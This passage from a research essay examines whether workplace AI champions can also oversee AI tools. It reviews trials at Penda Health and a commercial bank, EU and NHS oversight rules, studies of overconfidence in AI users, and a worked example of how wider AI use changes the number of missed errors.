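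Evaluations of AI imaging have come closer to measuring outcomes for patients. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* accompanied a randomised trial of software that picks out suspicious chest X-rays for immediate reporting. The researchers randomly assigned weekdays to AI triage or routine care, and their main measure was how long it took to diagnose lung cancer. A champion in the department would be there on both kinds of day, so the trial can test the software but not what the champion adds. The scribe studies don't compare clinicians with and without a champion either.

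Penda's study is the only hospital or clinic evaluation covered here that clearly describes the role of peer champions. Penda nominated high-performing clinicians at each clinic, who explained how they used the tool and coached colleagues weekly. The tool reduced treatment errors more once the champions were active, but this is weak evidence that they helped. Penda made other changes at the same time, and the difference between the two periods could be due to chance (a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07). For diagnostic tests, the reduction in errors was slightly smaller in the later period (10%, against 14%).

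The campaign also had little effect on the clinicians who most often left red alerts unresolved. The median clinician improved considerably, but the worst tenth slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged. Peer coaching may work best on people who are already willing to listen.

Penda guided the coaching by the share of visits that ended with a red alert, which tracks quality to some extent. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment signal was red and in 34% of those where it was green. A champion who coached colleagues until every signal was green would therefore still miss many errors. For diagnostic tests, the colour was no guide to quality, with errors in 29% of red visits and 31% of green ones. The reviewing physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, which would make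 real differences between the colours look smaller, but it is still risky to rely on the tool to grade its own users.

Penda's clinical quality team, rather than its champions, looked for harm from the tool. During the study, the team found no case in the staff's safety reports in which the tool's advice had caused harm. That is reassuring, but such reports can miss harm that nobody connects with the tool.

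Comparing Penda's earlier study with the later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues cannot show what the champions achieved. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool in the later trial, but the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some of the clinicians had probably already had the coaching. The two studies also measured compliance in different ways. In the later trial, clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed, and partly followed it in another 573.

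### Trials of AI champions and peer support

Many doctors no longer need persuading to use AI. In *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, Maw, Pandita and Burden (2026) cite a study in which two-thirds of American hospital doctors said they used it in their clinical work, mostly without their hospital having set it up. They argue that "adoption alone should not be considered success" and want more training in how to question AI systems and interpret the answers. The randomised trials they cite give this some support. In one, giving clinicians an AI model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning. In another, clinicians who had targeted training and a set order for consulting the AI became markedly more accurate. These trials tested training and workflow, so they support including teaching in a champion's job, but they don't show that a champion is the best person to do it.

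Trials of peer support for AI are only beginning. Five queries in late 2026, covering preprints, medical journals and the open web, found one registered trial of a peer-champion role, no completed trials, and no controlled study that measured champions' effect on safety. A search this small could have missed relevant studies.

Two other experiments tested related ideas. In one, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. worked with Microsoft's Copilot for a day. Half worked in pairs, following a set procedure for using the AI together, and then had training that presented it as a "thought partner". The rest worked in pairs however they liked and then had ordinary training on the tool's features. An AI model graded the documents they wrote, and the researchers recorded the employees' experiences and changes in their beliefs about AI. Because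 the same people got both the procedure and the new training, either could explain any difference between the groups in the later, individual task. The experiment did not involve champions, and a grade for a document's overall quality may not show whether it contains a serious mistake.

Alfaro et al. (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, registered a much larger trial at one of Europe's biggest banks, with OpenAI researchers among the investigators. They planned to randomly assign about 10,000 employees to short training sessions, encouraging emails, both or neither. The main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools. The other outcomes cover how often, how widely and for how long employees use AI, and what they think of it. This is a strong design for learning what raises uptake, but the main outcome counts more messages as greater success even if employees check none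 of the answers.

The registered trial of a peer role is more promising. Castro et al. (2026), in *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, are working with a commercial bank that is giving its loan officers an AI tool for assessing credit applications. Forty branches form 20 matched pairs, and one randomly chosen branch in each pair gets a "GenAI facilitator". The facilitators are employees whom the researchers or the bank picked beforehand as helpful and comfortable with technology. They encourage colleagues to use the tool, solve problems and share knowledge. All 40 branches get the tool and the standard training, so the trial compares branches with and without a champion under otherwise similar conditions, a comparison that most health-care research on champions lacks.

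The researchers also plan to assess the quality of the loan officers' credit decisions, as well as uptake. This is closer to a safety outcome than a count of messages, because a bad decision can harm the bank or leave a customer with a debt they cannot repay. But the registration does not define quality, and the facilitators' listed duties do not include looking for the tool's mistakes.

The trial may also be too small to detect a modest effect. With 20 branches in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between branches, or a somewhat smaller one if the pairs are well matched. If the share of poor credit decisions typically varied by 5 percentage points from branch to branch, the facilitators would have to cut it by about 4.4 points for the trial to have that chance of detecting an effect. The researchers hope to add the bank's other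 40 branches later, which would reduce the cut needed to about 3.1 points. The intervention started in September 2026 and runs to the end of 2027, but some of the worst lending decisions may take longer to come to light, because a borrower can keep up repayments for years before defaulting.

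## Whether an AI champion can also be an overseer

The facilitators in the bank trial do not have to look for the tool's mistakes, but an employer could easily add that duty to a champion's job. Whether one person can do both depends on what oversight requires. An overseer must be able to recognise the system's errors and have time to look for them. They need somewhere to report what they find, and either the authority to stop people using the tool or quick access to someone who has it. They also need enough independence to report bad news without harming their own position.

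### What the EU and the NHS ask of an overseer

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these organisations to monitor the system and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell the supplier and the regulator without undue delay and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's logs for at least six months, which lets an overseer review what it did.

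Article 26 does not mention independence or time, although "support" may include time. An employer could therefore appoint its keenest AI user as the overseer without breaking the rule, provided that person was competent and trained and had real authority.

No employer has to comply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late, and the Council of member states gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). The amendment left the wording on oversight unchanged (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*, July 2026 text).

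Many tools that AI champions promote will probably never fall under these rules. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. It also warns that firms often treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of human oversight.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has asked for a named overseer since at least 2018. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), a standard usually called DCB0160, requires health organisations that introduce or use IT systems to have a clinical safety officer. This officer must be a senior, registered clinician, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* The work includes a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation will control it,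 and a safety case, which sets out the evidence that the system is safe enough to use. This process can stop a tool before anybody uses it, whereas a champion usually starts once managers have chosen the tool.

The standard is weaker in practice than on paper. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that for now health bodies need only "have regard to" it, although future versions are likely to oblige them to comply. It also says the standard does not deal adequately with AI. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) agrees, arguing that the standard suits software that behaves predictably. NHS England's consultation on a new version closed in September 2026.

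Clinical safety officers also face some of the same problems as champions. In *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) examined hospital software for prescribing and recording medicines. It found that safety officers may have too little capacity to manage the risks and that no national body enforces the standard. A temporary project team usually chose the software and broke up after the launch. The hospital inspectorate told HSSIB that it looks at outcomes, such as whether a medication error occurred. Inspectors may therefore never examine whether the software is safe unless someone reports an error involving it.

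NHS patient safety specialists, who work on every kind of safety problem and not only on IT, are in the strongest position to oversee AI. NHS England's *Identifying patient safety specialists* (2020) says the role should be full time and devoted entirely to safety. NHS England's *Requirements for Patient Safety Specialists* (2023) gives them direct access to an executive and authority to make decisions within the organisation's existing structures. None of the champion roles in the previous section is comparable, and the busiest takes only two to four hours a week. The specialists also don't have to promote AI, so they have no adoption target that a safety warning could make them miss.

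### The argument against relying on champions

The case against using enthusiasts as overseers has four premises:

1. Champions raise the use of whatever they promote.
2. AI champions mostly promote the use of AI tools.
3. Wider use makes work safer only if the tool is safe for the task or staff get better at checking it.
4. Enthusiasm for a tool gives a champion neither independence nor authority.

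If all four hold, an organisation cannot count on its champions to keep its use of AI safe. Showing that champions make AI use more dangerous would also require evidence that the tools they spread do more harm than the work they replace.

The health-care trials support the claim that champions raise use, though often by a modest amount, so it is reasonable to doubt that an AI champion will change much. But this doubt doesn't support using champions as overseers, because a champion can fail to raise use without catching any errors.

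The role descriptions in the previous section support the view that AI champions mostly promote use. But they cover only what employers ask for, and a conscientious champion may do more, as the Norwegian nurse with the medicine cabinet did. Employers can't count on having such a person in every team.

The premise about wider use is true but incomplete, because a tool that makes mistakes can still be safer than people working without it. At Penda Health, clinicians who had the AI tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, so getting more of them to use it well probably improved safety. Whether the same holds for another tool depends on how often it errs, how often staff notice, and how often they would err without it.

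Champions do not gain authority by being enthusiastic. The local leads in EPOCH were senior doctors, and most still could not change what other departments did. An employer can give a champion the power to stop a tool, but that authority comes from the employer.

It is harder for a champion to be independent. If a tool fails badly, a champion who recommended it to 30 colleagues has to tell them the recommendation was wrong. If managers judge the champion by the number of active users, an honest report also hurts the champion's standing with them. The problem is much smaller when the champion promotes caution. For example, the physician in Montreal who campaigned against unnecessary urinary catheters had no reason to hide their risks.

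### When more use means more missed errors

An invented clinic writes 1,000 notes a week. AI drafts 300 of them, and 2% of the drafts contain a serious error. Staff catch 80% of these errors before they sign. The number that gets through is

*missed errors = AI drafts × error rate × (1 − share caught)*

which is 300 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 1.2 a week. Then a champion persuades colleagues to use AI for 600 notes. If nothing else changes, missed errors double to 2.4 a week. To bring them back to 1.2, staff would have to catch 90%. That sounds like a small improvement, but it means letting through half as many errors as before.

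The clinicians would also have made some errors in the 300 extra notes if they had written them without AI. The table shows the total errors across all 1,000 notes under three assumptions about how often a note written without AI contains a serious, uncorrected error.

| Handwritten notes with an uncorrected serious error | Before the champion | After, staff catch 80% | After, staff catch 90% | After, staff catch 60% |
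|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9 a week | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.4% | 4.0 a week | 4.0 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 8.2 a week | 6.4 | 5.2 | 8.8 |

If 2% of AI notes contain a serious error and checking catches 80% of those errors, 0.4% of the notes still contain one after checking. If clinicians make serious errors in more than 0.4% of the notes they write by hand, the champion makes the clinic safer just by spreading the tool. If they make them in fewer, the champion makes it less safe, unless checking improves.

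The last column is the most worrying because staff who sign twice as many drafts, nearly all of them fine, may read each one less carefully. If they catch only 60% of errors, the clinic ends up worse off than with handwriting in all three rows, including those where the tool would do better if staff checked as carefully as before.

Few organisations know any of these numbers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Only 11 were about documentation and other administrative work, and only 4 of those measured the quality of the output against a correct answer. Across the review, researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than what happened to patients.

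A clinic could measure its own catch rate, but it would take a lot of work. To tell 80% from 90% with the usual statistical power, it would need about 200 faulty drafts in each period it compared. At a 2% error rate, that means about 10,000 drafts per period, or four months of work even at the higher level of use, and somebody would have to check every draft independently. Planting known errors in practice notes would take far less time, although staff may read more carefully when they suspect a test.

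Auditing signed notes is also slow. With one missed error in every 250 AI notes, a champion who spent Trust Atlas's full reporting hour on audits each month, at five minutes a note, would need nearly two years to find one.

### Do enthusiasts know the faults best?

Champions use a tool most, so they have plausibly seen it fail most often, which is an argument for letting them oversee it. Somebody who has used an AI scribe for a thousand consultations should know that it struggles when several people talk at once. But they may still miss a particular error in a fluent paragraph at the end of a shift, and there is little evidence that keen users are better at noticing such errors.

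In the best-known study, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from the US law school entrance test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right. A larger group that had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

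Much of that overconfidence seems to have been overconfidence in ChatGPT. Participants guessed that it would have got nearly 18 of the 20 questions right on its own, but it averaged 13.7. They also had trouble telling which of their own answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong.

Participants then rated their own knowledge of AI. Those who rated their technical understanding higher did not get more questions right, but they overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was only 0.21 (a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.33). Someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated their score by about 4.3 questions, compared with 3.5 for someone at the average. Self-rated skill in using AI and in judging its output were not significantly linked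 to overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution because the correlations are small.

The researchers' university, Aalto, was less cautious in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. This article describes the later journal version, which had about 500 participants in two experiments, and quotes one of the researchers as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The 2024 preprint supports a weaker claim, and only for technical knowledge. The literacy scores were also self-ratings, and *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-rated and tested AI literacy do not match. People who rate themselves generously on one question may do so on every question, which could produce a small correlation even if knowledge had no effect.

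A less famous result from the preprint matters more for choosing an overseer. Fernandes and colleagues measured how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, which is close to what an overseer does, and found that this ability was unrelated to AI literacy of any kind. On this evidence, people who consider themselves good with AI are no better at sensing when an answer is wrong, and not clearly worse. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on such questions than the 2024 model used in the experiment, so the gap between people's actual and estimated scores has probably shrunk, but people may also find it harder to keep looking for mistakes when they are rare.

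*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), an essay on these results, points out that AI lets a novice produce work that looks like an expert's. A manager who appoints the person with the most impressive AI-assisted work may therefore have little evidence of whether that person could spot a flaw in it.

Overconfidence does not always lead to overreliance. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overrated their own performance relied on the AI system significantly less than others and did worse overall. The two findings are compatible if people who overrate themselves tend to ignore good advice, while people who overrate the tool tend to accept bad advice. Enthusiasts seem more likely to accept bad advice, but neither experiment recruited them.

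*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI literature-review assistant that made users stop and check at set points, but 22 of 63 participants still expressed high trust in its summaries without further checking. Trust was higher among those who expected the tool to save them more time (correlation 0.30). Champions usually advertise time savings, so the people they win over may be those least inclined to check. The correlation comes from a small sample and describes attitudes, not whether anyone let an error through.

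Expertise in the subject doesn't guarantee good use of AI either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams could consult two AI systems, and overall they used the advice well. When their own answer was right, wrong advice misled them only 1.7% of the time, and they failed to take up correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. But a team's quiz skill did not predict how well it used AI. When a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct advice 64.5% of the time. This matters for champions who recommend asking a second AI for confirmation.

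Another problem is who volunteers to be a champion. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people saw an AI make errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks, and the more errors they saw, the less they were willing to pay for it. People who have noticed many errors are therefore less likely to volunteer. Some volunteers will be keen because the tool works well for their own tasks, which makes them poor guides to how well it does other people's. Others will be keen because they missed its mistakes.

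Enthusiasts' reports of their own habits may be inaccurate too. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. Many of the tasks were trivial, such as adding 27 and 56, so the result may not apply to writing a long report. Still, it is a reason to check a champion's claims about time saved and careful use against records.

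None of these experiments compared champions with their colleagues, so it is still unknown whether champions catch more errors. An employer could find out by giving volunteers and non-volunteers the same set of notes with planted errors. The test would take an afternoon and would be a better way to choose an overseer than asking who likes the tool.

### Being close to the work

Champions have an advantage as overseers because they work alongside the people who use the tool. Colleagues may tell a champion over lunch about a strange answer they would never report on an incident form, and the champion knows which mistakes matter in that team's work. A central safety team may not learn of these problems until someone is harmed.

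A person who sees only one team's work will struggle to recognise a rare fault. Suppose an AI scribe drops a drug allergy from one note in 2,000. A team that writes 100 notes a week would see the fault about once every 20 weeks and may well put it down to bad luck. An overseer who receives reports from ten such teams would see it about once every two weeks, if the teams reported every case, and could notice the pattern.

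HSSIB found that hospitals relied on informal networks to share problems with their medicines software, and that concerns did not always reach the people who needed to know. AI champions are a similar informal network unless someone outside it collects their reports and has to respond. Champions' closeness to the work is a good reason to have them listen for problems, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether a fault is serious enough to stop the tool, particularly if they persuaded their colleagues to use it.

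### Champions for security, privacy and ethics

An employer could also define the champion's role around safe use from the start. Health care has examples, such as the catheter champion, and the AI Council Toolkit's template does much the same for AI. Technology companies have also had employees promote security, privacy or ethics within product teams. These employees have the safety motive that AI enthusiasts may lack, but they have little power, so their experience shows how much motivation can achieve without it.

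Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021), in *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*, interviewed 12 people who argued for users' privacy inside software teams. These champions faced obstacles such as colleagues who did not care about privacy, competing priorities, poor tools and a lack of clear measures of success. They worked mainly through informal conversations, support from managers and written guidelines. They thought that reviewing code together and practical training taught colleagues more than general awareness sessions did.

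Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied employees responsible for bringing ethics into technology companies' products. These employees struggled to get attention in firms focused on product launches and numerical targets, because ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising a problem was also personally risky, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

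Both studies are based on interviews, so they describe the work but cannot show whether products became safer. But these champions believed in caution and still had trouble putting it into practice, much like EPOCH's senior doctors. AI champions who took on safety duties would face the same difficulties, and it would also be awkward for them to have promoted the tool.

A champion who promotes safety may also have to be less popular. *Usable Is Not Enough* cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making people think before they accept an AI's answer reduces overreliance, but that users like such systems less than ones that let them act quickly. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of systems that explain their answers or show how certain they are. These features helped in 38 studies, but in 22 some styles of explanation added to clinicians' mental load or led them to trust the AI too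 much, so telling colleagues to read the explanation is not enough. An employer who wants a champion to promote checks that slow people down has to accept lower satisfaction scores, and perhaps lower use.

### If the alternative is nobody

The strongest practical argument for letting champions act as overseers is that many organisations have no one else to do it, while their staff use AI anyway, as Maw and colleagues note of American hospital doctors. A small firm, for example, will not hire a full-time safety specialist for its chatbot. A keen volunteer who sometimes hears about problems is better than no one, provided everybody knows how little the volunteer checks.

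An AI champion who does not oversee the software could leave an organisation less safe than if it had no champion. Staff who know their department has a champion may assume that somebody responsible has checked the software, as a radiologist quoted by Goerss and colleagues did, and a manager may put the champion on the organisation chart as proof of oversight.

In the invented clinic, a small drop in staff vigilance would add more missed errors than the champion would find. Suppose staff relax slightly because they think the champion is checking, and catch 75% of serious errors instead of 80%. Missed errors would rise from 2.4 to 3.0 a week, which is about 2.6 more a month. A champion who audits 12 signed notes a month would find about one missed error every 17 months.
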